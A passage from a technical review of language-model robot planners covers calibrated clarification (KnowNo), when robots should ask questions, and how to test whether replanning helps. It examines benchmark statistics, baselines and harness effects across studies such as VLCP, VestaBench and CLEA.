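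The 80% rate is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. With only 19 examples, the true rate for a particular set can easily be nine points higher or lower. With the 400 examples that Ren and colleagues used, the typical difference is under two points. They also tightened the threshold so that 99% of calibration sets would give at least the target rate. For a target of 85%, this means calibrating for an error rate of about 11% instead of 15%. A person needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step examples.

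In a plan with five independent steps, an 80% chance of success at each step would leave only a 33% chance for the whole plan. What the robot does at one step also changes what it faces at the next, so the steps are not independent draws from the same distribution. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole task as one example and give it the lowest score that any of its correct steps received. If the correct steps scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.35, 0.95 and 0.7, the task scores 0.35. The system calibrates on these task scores and applies the resulting threshold at every step. If the correct option passes at the step where it scores lowest, it passes at all of them, so the promised rate holds for the complete task.

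The guarantee no longer holds if the new tasks differ from the calibration set. For example, a threshold calibrated in a home with three mugs is of little use in an office with forty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, notes that the assumption behind the method is less plausible when decisions are made in sequence.

Even where the target success rate holds, it is an average over tasks. If half the instructions are clear and half ambiguous, a robot could meet its 80% target by getting all the clear ones right and only 60% of the ambiguous ones.

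The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the planner includes every relevant object, and that the skills work. If the camera misses the second mug, the text lists only one, and the planner has no reason to ask which mug the person means.

Above all, the guarantee limits errors, not questions. A robot that asked at every step would satisfy it.

### KnowNo's success and help rates

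Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked and with a simpler rule, which added options in order of score, highest first, until their combined score passed a fixed level. They tuned the simpler rule to make about as many planning errors as KnowNo, so that the two would differ mainly in how many questions they asked. In one test, an arm sorted three toy foods according to preferences that the instructions only partly revealed. In the other, a mobile robot handled single requests in an office kitchen.

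| Test | Method | Task success | Help requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | Never asks | 38% | none |
| | Simpler rule | 72% | at 72% of steps |
| | KnowNo | 74% | at 58% of steps |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 51% | none |
| | Simpler rule | 75% | in 81% of tasks |
| | KnowNo | 76% | in 67% of tasks |

In the kitchen, KnowNo completed 25 more tasks out of 100 than the robot that never asked for help. It made 67 requests per 100 tasks, or 2.7 for each extra success, compared with 3.4 for the simpler rule. The sorting robot, however, asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

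KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan but not whether the robot completes the task. In the kitchen test, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time, just above its 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

Those scenes were simple and came from the same source as the calibration examples. Ivanova and colleagues tried KnowNo and two related methods on their harder kitchen instructions, each paired with a clear version of the same task. With GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models, the methods usually asked about almost everything or almost nothing, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. For every method, the overlap between the options it kept and the truly plausible objects was below 20%. A plain prompt that had the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" often did better.

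Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the models, especially the GPT ones, gave nearly all the probability to their first choice. Conformal prediction can adjust a threshold, but if clear and ambiguous tasks get the same scores, no threshold can separate them. These models are now old, and the result may not carry over to newer ones.

Later work keeps the calibration and tries to improve its inputs. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner to keep fewer options and ask for less help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the method to a vision-language model that judges a robot's possible actions. Its score penalises the model for leaving out any suitable option, so that the robot asks about all of them instead of guessing which one the person wants.

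### Do current models notice ambiguity?

Unclear requests are common. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 50 people write questions for a household robot after watching videos of rooms. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% lacked information the robot would need.

They then built 1,636 questions that a robot should decline to answer as they stand. People recognised 91% of these. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the six models, recognising 43%, while GPT-5 recognised 22% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 1%. The models did worst when a question could refer to several objects, such as "What is on the white cabinet?" in a room with more than one white cabinet. No model recognised more than 11% of these cases, compared with 89% for people.

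*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency with instructions to robots. Its 6,069 instructions, each paired with a photograph, were ambiguous, impossible or based on a false assumption. One was to put a keyboard inside a cup. Gemini 2.5 Flash held back most often, in 39.0% of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model built for planning robot tasks, held back in only 16.5%.

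Better prompts raised that last figure to 93.6%, which suggests that the model could often recognise the problem but defaulted to acting. However, holding back was the right response to every instruction in the test, so a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore does not show how often the prompted model would stop when a request was clear.

A fair test has to mix clear and unclear tasks, so that an agent loses marks both for guessing and for asking unnecessarily. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removes the object or the destination from half the goals in ALFWorld, the text-based household environment from earlier sections. "Put a clean mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere".

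Recent computer-use agents ask too rarely, and often ask unnecessary questions when they do. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests them with simulated users who leave some requirements unstated, mostly when they want information. On those information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked across the whole benchmark, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

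Telling an agent to ask more questions does not solve this problem. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, adding a clarification phase raised the success rate and uncovered more of the missing information, but a smaller share of the questions were necessary. The test separates details the agent could find in the user's history from details only the user can supply, so it can count a question as unnecessary even when the instruction is incomplete.

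### What a question gains

An agent that can't ask questions is unlikely to complete a task when only the person knows a missing detail. In *AmbiBench* (2026), a phone agent that completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions completed none when the instructions were ambiguous, and a weaker agent that could ask did better.

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ESearch-R1*, measured success and the burden of asking together. Their agent had to find one particular object in a simulated home, given a request that fitted two to five objects. It could move, ask, or consult its memory of what it had already seen. Moving cost 1 per unit of distance, consulting memory 0.01, and the first question 0.5, with each further question costing more. The simulated person also became less helpful with every question. Zhou and colleagues scored each agent by

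$$\text{success rate} \times \frac{2.0}{\max(\text{average cost},\, 2.0)}$$

where 2.0 is roughly the cost of an ideal run.

| Agent | Success rate | Average cost of successful runs | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks once, then searches | 18.9% | 4.2 | 0.09 |
| ReAct with Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 60.0% | 3.3 | 0.36 |
| ReAct with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.9% | 2.6 | 0.46 |
| ESearch-R1 | 61.5% | 1.6 | 0.59 |
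| ESearch-R1, unable to ask | 10.5% | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Three of these agents have nearly the same success rate, but their costs differ because ESearch-R1 had learned by trial and error to ask or consult its memory before moving. The agent that could not ask has the lowest average cost, but that figure is misleading because the agent seldom succeeded and the average excludes its failures.

The drop from 61.5% to 10.5% probably overstates how much questions help. A blind guess among at most five objects should be right at least a fifth of the time, so the agent did worse than chance. It had learned to rely on questions and had no other strategy.

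Asking the user a question can also fail to help. In *PersonaCUABench*, when an agent asked about a requirement the user had omitted from an information task, it then met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases. When the request kept its original wording, agents met the same requirements 61% of the time. Among runs of the same task, those in which the agent asked a question scored higher than those without one for four models and lower for five. Part of the problem was the simulated user, whose answers added details that were not in the task 78% of the time and contradicted the task 9% of the time.

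### Putting a price on the question

Pathak and Krishna work out when a robot should ask after a failure. Let $p$ be the chance that its own diagnosis is right. The correct repair costs 1 unit, and a wrong one costs 10 more because the robot has to undo it and start again. The expected cost of acting is therefore

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 11 = 11 - 10p$$

Asking costs 3 units of the person's attention. The answer is right 80% of the time, vague 15% of the time, which leaves the robot with its own diagnosis, and wrong 5% of the time:

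$$3 + 0.8 \cdot 1 + 0.15\,(11 - 10p) + 0.05 \cdot 11 = 6 - 1.5p$$

The expected costs of acting and asking are equal at $p \approx 0.59$. If the robot is right 40% of the time, the expected cost is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. At 80%, the expected cost is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so it should act. This threshold depends heavily on the cost of a question. At 1 unit, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 82% sure. At 6 units, it should ask only when it is less than 24% sure, and at 10 units it should never ask.

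Six open vision-language models received these choices, with the price of asking stated in the prompt. The models had 7 to 16 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. Three asked every time at every price. Another asked in 19% to 29% of cases, even when the price was low enough that it should always have asked. The models' stated confidence was also not a useful guide to when to ask. On failed grasps, one model always reported 50 out of 100 and another always reported 100.

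The value of $p$ should therefore come from a test. For each type of decision, an engineer can run the planner on a few dozen cases with known answers, count how often it is right, and use that rate in an ordinary rule for choosing between acting and asking. One rate per type of decision can't identify the individual hard cases, but the rule still adjusts to the price of asking.

### How an answer enters the plan

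The simplest way to use a person's answer is to let it select the next step. In KnowNo, the person chooses from the remaining options, or supplies the step directly if the right option is E. The robot then carries it out.

Other systems add the answer to the planner's text, as Inner Monologue did with human feedback, and let the model continue. In an example from *SG-CoT* (2026), a person wants the block in the red bowl moved to the green bowl. The planner looks up the red bowls in a graph of the scene and finds two. It then looks up their contents and finds a yellow block in one and a blue block in the other, so it only has to ask which block the person means. After the person replies "The blue block", the planner checks that there is only one green bowl and calls the skill with the blue block as its object.

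In a longer plan, the person's answer should replace the vague phrase everywhere. If the person picks the blue mug, the goal and every later step and check should refer to `mug_2`. Otherwise a later replan may start from "the clean mug" and run into the same ambiguity.

Models can have trouble using a person's answers. In the tests by Pathak and Krishna, asking one question raised the models' accuracy from at most 40% to between 70% and 81%, but the simulated person answered in nearly the same words as the listed options. When the answers sounded more like ordinary speech, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for one model and from 77% to 48% for another, but hardly changed for two others.

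A person's answer can be ambiguous, or the robot may be unable to process it. In one of Liu and Yang's scenes, the robot named three medicines and the person asked for one for stomach and intestinal problems, which arguably fit both the digestive tablets and the probiotic tablets. In another scene, a rival method asked whether the person meant the object with the colourful pattern. The person gave the medicine's name, and the robot repeated the question because it could only process yes or no.

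The wording of the question can prevent some of this. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a system that chooses which feature to ask about by weighing how well it separates the objects against how easily a person can answer. For example, asking "The blue mug or the white one?" is better than asking which mug is 9 cm tall, even if height separates them just as well. In a test with 120 scenes, the system identified the right object in 88.5% of cases.

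### Corrections that nobody asked for

People also correct robots without being asked, so they can catch mistakes even when the planner's confidence is high.

When a person speaks or types, Hi Robot's upper model responds at once instead of waiting for its one-second timer, and it uses the current camera images to interpret the remark. In a table-clearing test, the robot had picked up a bowl to throw away when the person said "that's not trash", and it put the bowl back down. The model needed the images to identify "that". It can also reply aloud to confirm or ask a question.

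A remark such as "leave it alone" interrupts the robot's task, so the system needs to know when to resume. In Hi Robot, the person signals that the robot may go back to the earlier task. This is simple, but the person has to keep track of the interruption. A remark like "I'm allergic to pickles" should never expire, so it belongs with the person's stored constraints, but "that's not trash" stops applying once the robot puts the bowl down.

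Shi and colleagues had few recordings of people interrupting robots, so they generated the interruptions with a large vision-language model. They cut recordings of people operating the robots into short skills and gave the model each skill with its images. The model then wrote something a person might have said just before the skill. For a recording of a robot picking up a chocolate bar, it might write "Can you get me something sweet?"

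A version trained without the invented remarks still gave commands that suited the images, but it ignored corrections such as "this is not trash" and put pickles in sandwiches for people who had said they didn't want them. When GPT-4o was the upper model, it sometimes responded to a changed request by telling the robot to pick up something new while its gripper was full. A controller with no upper model did not react to remarks made during the task.

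Comparisons between systems should count corrections as well as questions. A robot that never asks but needs three corrections per task still takes work from a person, who has to watch it the whole time to catch its mistakes.

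## Testing whether replanning helped

Suppose a robot that replans puts the mug away in 14 of 20 attempts, and a robot that follows its first plan does so in 9. Replanning may be the reason, but the replanning robot may also have had more time, more tries at each skill or a better prompt. With 20 attempts each, the gap could also be luck. Published comparisons often leave several of these explanations open.

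### Removing only the later planner calls

A fair comparison keeps the model, skills, tasks and time limit the same and removes only the planner calls after the first. A system that replans after a failure also tries again, samples the model again and gives it new information. Any of these could produce the gain, so comparing two versions isn't enough. Four versions that use the same success detector can separate these effects. The results here are invented.

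| Version | After the detector reports a failure | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Plan once | the robot carries on with the plan | 40% |
| Plain retry | the robot repeats the skill | 58% |
| Replan without information | the planner writes new steps, knowing only which steps the robot has tried | 60% |
| Replan with information | the planner also receives the failure report and the current scene | 72% |

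Replanning with information about what happened beats planning once by 32 points, but 18 of those points come from repeating the skill, which needs no language model. Another 2 come from asking the model again, and 12 from telling it what happened.

The plan-once version should also be designed carefully. Its prompt should ask for the whole task, include the same scene description as the other versions, and allow checks like ProgPrompt's assertions. It also helps to start every version from the same first plan, as Wang and colleagues did in their tabletop study, so that a lucky first plan helps them all equally.

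Every version should have the same limit on actions, and retries should count toward it. The number of planner calls will necessarily differ between versions, so the results should report it. The time limit should include the planner's computation time whenever a real robot would have to wait for it. Many simulators pause while the model runs, so their timings leave out this delay.

The tests should include runs with and without disturbances. Undisturbed runs show how often needless replanning spoils a good plan, and disturbed runs show how often the system recovers. The two sets need separate success rates, because a combined rate depends on how often the experimenters interfered, as in Inner Monologue's kitchen experiments. Tying a disturbance to an event, such as the robot lifting the mug, is better than tying it to a time, because a robot with a slow planner may not have reached the mug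 after thirty seconds.

### How many runs are enough

A success rate from a few runs is a rough estimate, and an interval shows how rough. For a success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ runs, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z = 1.96$ gives 95% confidence. The robot with 14 successes in 20 has an interval from 48% to 85%, and the one with 9 has an interval from 26% to 66%.

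The number of runs needed depends mostly on the size of the difference in success rates. The table assumes that planning once succeeds 40% of the time and that the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

| Success with replanning | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 45% | about 1,530 |
| 50% | about 385 |
| 60% | about 95 |
| 70% | about 40 |

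Running the planner with and without replanning on the same starting layouts usually reduces the number of trials needed, because the experimenter can compare the results layout by layout. Repeating one task many times doesn't replace testing many tasks, since replanning may help with one task and hurt with another.

Hundreds of runs are possible on real robots. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes a test by XDOF, a robotics company, with 16 tasks and 30 repetitions of each. Six identical workstations running in parallel could complete all 480 runs in a day, and people labelled the failed grasps and collisions. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of runs with a two-armed robot, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. A difference that large over 480 runs is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test compared two models, but the same set-up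 could compare open-loop and closed-loop planning.

### VLCP: 20 tasks against 2

In VLCP, GPT-5.5 rewrites a simulated arm's control code every 50 steps. For an unusually direct test of this replanning, Naouali and colleagues also ran the system with a single model call at the start, so that one program controlled the arm for the whole episode. Both versions used the same simulator, model and 57 tasks, with one 500-step episode per task. The intervals in the table are recalculated with the Wilson formula.

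| Tasks | Rewrites every 50 steps | Writes once |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and put it in a basket | 6 of 10 (31–83%) | 1 of 10 (2–40%) |
| Kitchen scenes | 10 of 30 (19–51%) | 1 of 30 (1–17%) |
| Living-room scenes | 4 of 17 (10–47%) | 0 of 17 (0–18%) |
| **All tasks** | **20 of 57 (24–48%)** | **2 of 57 (1–12%)** |

Naouali and colleagues write that the two intervals don't overlap in any of the three groups, but the formula they name gives overlapping intervals in the first and third. The overall result is still secure. Even if the two one-call successes were on tasks that the replanning version failed, the versions would differ on 22 tasks, and the replanning version would have succeeded on 20 of them. If the versions were equally good, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 8,000 tries.

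With one episode per task, we can't tell whether the system can do a task reliably or succeeded by luck. In a separate test, Naouali and colleagues ran VLCP ten times on each of six basket tasks, and it succeeded in 40% of runs. That is well below the 60% from one run of each of the ten tasks, but still inside the interval.

So something about the replanning version made it better. Whether that was replanning itself depends on how good the one-call version was, and the prompt makes that comparison a problem. Under the published prompt, each call needs to handle only "the *next* phase of the task", about 50 steps, and not the full plan. The prompt also describes its three worked examples as each covering a single phase. In one, the program closes the gripper on a milk carton and assumes that an earlier program has already lowered the hand.

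These instructions suit a system that will call the model again. A model that gets only one call and follows them might write a program that reaches for the object and stops. Naouali and colleagues don't say whether they changed the prompt for the one-call version. An unchanged prompt could explain its one success in ten on the simplest tasks, but that result could also mean that GPT-5.5 writes poor long programs. A single program can do tasks of this kind. In CaP-X, the researchers' own programs lifted a cube.

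Testing this would take 57 more model calls, with a prompt that asks for the complete task. If that prompt raised the one-call version from 2 successes to 12, the remaining difference of 8 tasks could be due to chance.

### What recovered the missed grasps?

Naouali and colleagues also measured how often the arm recovered from a failed grasp in 75 pick-and-place episodes, some from outside the 57-task comparison. They counted a grasp as failed if the hand was near the object with the gripper closed but the object hadn't left the surface. At least one grasp failed in 55 episodes. In 15 of these (27%, interval 17% to 40%), a later program picked the object up, typically three replans after the miss. In the other 40, the arm never secured the object before time ran out.

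They report the one-call version's recovery rate as zero "by construction", because it never looks at the scene again. The model doesn't look again, but its program receives the arm's position and the exact position of each object at every step. The program could check whether the pudding has risen off the table and, if not, open the gripper and try again, much as a ProgPrompt assertion would. Whether GPT-5.5 wrote such checks needs to be measured, and asking for them in the prompt would probably produce more.

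The experiment doesn't show that images made the difference, because it didn't include a run without them. Naouali and colleagues argue that camera views let the model diagnose a miss, and some of the code it wrote does describe one. But each replanning prompt also contains the objects' exact positions, so the model could tell that a pudding hadn't been lifted because it was still at table height.

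Exact positions also make it hard to predict the result on a real robot. With a camera-based detector, the first reach would miss more often, so replanning would have more failures to fix, but the later programs would use the same faulty positions.

A plain-retry version is also missing. It would rerun the first program from the beginning whenever the object was still on the table. If that recovered most of the 15 objects, the gain would come mainly from having another attempt, and if it recovered few, from rewriting the program.

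### VestaBench: one-go and stepwise planning

*VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) compared two ways of using the same model on 150 household tasks, 100 in the simulator VirtualHome and 50 in another, BEHAVIOR. In "one-go" planning, the model writes every action at once. In "stepwise" planning, it chooses one action, receives the simulator's reply and then chooses the next.

| Model | Simulator | One-go plans that could run | One-go success | Stepwise success |
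|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | VirtualHome | 13% | 10% | 42% |
| | BEHAVIOR | 42% | 32% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | VirtualHome | 11% | 9% | 41% |
| | BEHAVIOR | 32% | 22% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | VirtualHome | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| | BEHAVIOR | 50% | 50% | 62% |

Stepwise planning did better in all six comparisons. The gap on BEHAVIOR with GPT-4.1 is only six tasks and could be due to chance, but the three VirtualHome gaps are too large to be explained that way.

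The third column explains most of the difference. One-go plans that could run from start to finish usually worked. With GPT-4.1, 23 of the 24 executable VirtualHome plans succeeded, as did all 25 on BEHAVIOR. With Qwen3-32B, the figures were 9 of 11 and 11 of 16. But in every row, at least half of the one-go plans could not run to the end because they contained an invalid action, such as one naming an object that didn't exist. A stepwise agent that made the same kind of mistake could read the error and try something else.

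The experiment therefore shows that feedback on invalid actions is very useful, but not that a planner needs an observation after every action. Checking the plan against the simulator's rules beforehand, or replanning once after the first error, might have caught many of the same errors. Sadhu and colleagues tested neither with one-go planning. The two methods also used different numbers of actions, averaging 7 for one-go plans and 19 for stepwise runs with GPT-4.1-mini in VirtualHome.

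VestaBench also measures whether the agent finished safely. One task is to make toast, and the toaster has to be off afterwards. Because the VirtualHome set has 100 tasks, the percentages are also counts:

| Model | Method | Completed safely | Completed unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | One-go | 8 | 2 |
| | Stepwise | 24 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | One-go | 20 | 3 |
| | Stepwise | 29 | 18 |

Stepwise planning completed more tasks safely, but it also completed many more unsafely. An agent that keeps going until it meets the goal has more chances to leave something switched on. Whether the extra successes are worth it depends on how serious the harm is, so a comparison should report unsafe endings separately from the success rate.

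Sadhu and colleagues then gave the agents another trial after feedback on the last one. Adding this to ReAct, which combines stepwise planning with written reasoning, raised GPT-4.1-mini from 47% to 54% in VirtualHome and from 60% to 78% on BEHAVIOR. The feedback came from GPT-4.1, a stronger model than the planner. When the planner wrote its own feedback, it reached 52% and 72%, so some of the gain may have come from the stronger model's feedback. A second trial without feedback would show how much of the gain came from the extra attempt alone.

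### CLEA: three trials per task

Tests on real robots are slower and often have too few runs. In *CLEA*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2025) put two robots in a small kitchen with ten movable objects. One robot had two arms and could drive around, and the other was a single fixed arm. They ran three trials on each of four tasks, which involved finding objects, moving them or both.

CLEA splits planning among several models. One describes the camera images, one summarises the history, and one sets a sub-goal and plans a short sequence of actions to reach it. Before each action, a critic checks the action against the camera image and either approves it or sends the planner a reason to change it.

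The baseline, which Lei and colleagues call open-loop, writes a full action sequence and follows it until it ends or an action goes wrong. It can then replan once, so under Wang and colleagues' definition it is a closed-loop planner limited to one replan. It also lacks CLEA's memory and sub-goals, so the comparison tests the combined effect of these and additional replanning.

Lei and colleagues report that CLEA improved the success rate by 67.3% over the baseline and by 42.0% over a version of CLEA without the critic. If each system had 12 trials, the success rate could not have risen by exactly 67.3 percentage points or by 67.3% in relative terms, so the first figure must be some other kind of average. With so few trials, the counts would be more informative. Six successes in 12, for example, give a confidence interval from 25% to 75%.

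The baseline failed every trial of the two tasks that combined searching with moving things. Lei and colleagues also sorted the critic's 18 objections by cause, and these may be more useful than the overall score:

- 8 actions rested on an assumption that had proved false, such as an object being in the refrigerator.
- 6 actions were redundant, often because the robot had already done them.
- 2 actions were in the wrong format.
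- 2 plans were unworkable.

The largest group needed new information about the kitchen. Most of the others needed only a good record of what the robot had done, or a program to check command formats. A plan-once system could have some of that without calling the planner again.

### Baselines that don't match their labels

ProLoop's results include a baseline that Zou and colleagues call "Plan-Only". It is an agent that chooses one action, receives the environment's reply and then chooses the next, without writing out its reasoning, although the name suggests a planner that writes its plan once. Its high token use is consistent with a model that rereads a growing history before every action.

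Both this baseline and ProLoop were closed-loop, so the gap between them measures the effect of reasoning, sub-goals and progress checks. The study doesn't show how open-loop planning compares, because none of its methods made a single plan and carried it out without further observation.

The four studies use similar labels for quite different systems:

| Study | Label | What the baseline does after the first model call | What else differs |
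|---|---|---|---|
| VLCP | open-loop | runs one program that reads object positions at every step | possibly a prompt written for short programs |
| VestaBench | one-go | runs the list of actions, which fails if any is invalid | tolerance of invalid actions |
| CLEA | open-loop | runs the list and replans once after an error | memory, sub-goals and a critic |
| ProLoop | Plan-Only | calls the model again after every observation | reasoning, sub-goals and progress checks |

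A useful description of each version states what can change the next action and what can trigger another planner call. Testing whether replanning helps requires a baseline in which nothing can trigger another planner call.

### The software around the model

The software between the model and the task, often called the harness, includes prompts, memory, retries and stopping rules. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the harness often affects the score more than the choice between similarly capable models does. The decision to replan is also part of the harness, since a model only gets another turn if the software calls it.

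On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks for software agents, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% with the same harness. Changing only the harness raised the score of one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, from 45.9% to 55.4%. On a smaller test, GPT-5 scored 46% with one harness and 12% with another.

Choosing similar models partly determines the result of the comparison, because their scores will be similar. The cited harness changes also include deliberate attempts to raise the score, which makes large shifts more likely. But the examples do show that two published scores from different harnesses aren't enough to determine which model or way of planning is better.

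Zhang and colleagues consider two designs valid. A study can use one harness for every model, or it can test every combination of model and harness. With $B(M,H)$ as the score of model $M$ in harness $H$, the second design splits the variation in scores into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}_H[B]\big)}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_H\big(\mathbb{E}_M[B]\big)}_{\text{harness}} + \text{interaction}$$

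Much of the variation in replanning results can come from the interaction, the part that depends on the particular pairing of model and planning method. On the cubes task of Wang and colleagues, replanning every two actions raised Gemini's score from 14% to 78% but lowered Llama's from 71% to 31%. The models differ by 5 points when averaged over the two planning methods, and the methods differ by 12 when averaged over the two models. The interaction accounts for 94% of the variation, so testing only one of these models would have led to a confident conclusion that was wrong for the other.

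The same dependence appears in robotics. Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) follows the advice fairly closely by testing navigation and manipulation under one protocol and then varying the harness.

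Results still depend heavily on the model when models differ in ability. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), several models chose movement targets for a simulated robot through the same interface. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts across 42 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did far worse. The study also warns against confusing learning from demonstrations with correcting mistakes during a run. Showing GPT-6 Astra one demonstration from a different layout lowered its success rate, yet in selected episodes it revised its movements after seeing the result of the previous one. These episodes show that the model can correct itself, but measuring how often it does so would require also counting the episodes in which it didn't.

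The essential details of a replanning study are the full prompts for both versions, what triggers a planner call, what history the call includes, how many retries the software allows and when it stops. The main doubt about VLCP would be easy to settle if Naouali and colleagues had published the one-call prompt.

### Counting calls and minutes

VLCP's replanning version made an average of 8.9 model calls per episode, compared with one call without replanning. Over 57 tasks, that is about 450 extra calls for 18 extra successes, or 25 calls per extra success. Each call took a median of 18.8 seconds and a mean of 25.9, so each extra success required about 11 minutes of model time. This might be acceptable for a robot that tidies overnight but not for one on a production line.

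Success rates can fail to reflect most of what feedback does. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, describes an experiment on the simulated benchmark RoboColiseum that removed one kind of feedback, the report of how far each movement had strayed from its target, and left everything else in place.

| | With movement-error feedback | Without it |
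|---|---|---|
| Success on instruction-following tasks | 90% | 80% |
| Planning decisions per task | 16.7 | 35.6 |
| Time per task | 32.5 minutes | 58.3 minutes |

Without the report, the success rate fell by only 10 points, but the system needed twice as many decisions and nearly twice as long. It was still closed-loop and made up for much of the loss by trying again. Removing the history had a clearer effect on the outcome. In a task that involved putting a block in a box, the full system succeeded in all four layouts and the version without history in two. In both failures, the robot picked up the block and then repeated the same unsuccessful attempt to place it.

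Delay can also make a simulated result impossible to reproduce on a real robot. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), the model guided a simulated robot through 30 seconds of walking. This took 250 model calls of about 40 seconds each, or 2 hours and 46 minutes. The simulator paused the physics during every call, but a real robot would have had to keep its balance while it waited.

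Direct control by the model also used many tokens, 1.13 billion on 50 manipulation tasks, or about 23 million per attempt. When a trained controller did part of the work, the total was 625 million. If a study reports only success rates, a 2,000-token plan and a 23-million-token run count the same when both succeed.

### A humanoid that succeeds in 61 of 100 episodes

The most recent broad test of language models controlling a robot is *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It gave models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models attempted ten household and light industrial tasks, such as carrying a box to a shelf, playing a melody on a toy piano and loading a dishwasher.

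For each task, a model first practiced for five episodes in different scenes. It kept only the notes and code it wrote, then attempted the task in ten new scenes, starting each with a fresh copy of those files. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

Success varied widely between tasks. Of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes, 30 came from three tasks it completed every time: the toy piano, the abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives by conveyor. On the other seven tasks, it succeeded in 31 of 70 episodes. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

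GPT-6.2 Astra could almost certainly replan, because the models had the robot's camera and ran inside coding-agent software, which normally returns the result of each command to the model before it writes the next one. Artificial Analysis compared models rather than ways of planning, so the 61% doesn't show how much this feedback contributed.

The practice episodes add another feedback loop. A model that dropped a box in practice could write down why and change its code before the scored episodes began, so a robot that never replanned during a scored episode might still benefit from earlier failures. This set-up would be a good test of replanning. Each model could run the same ten scenes twice, starting from the same notes and code, once with its normal access and once with a single look through the camera and a single program. The program should be able to read the robot's sensors and run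 its own checks, so that the only thing removed is the chance to call the model again.
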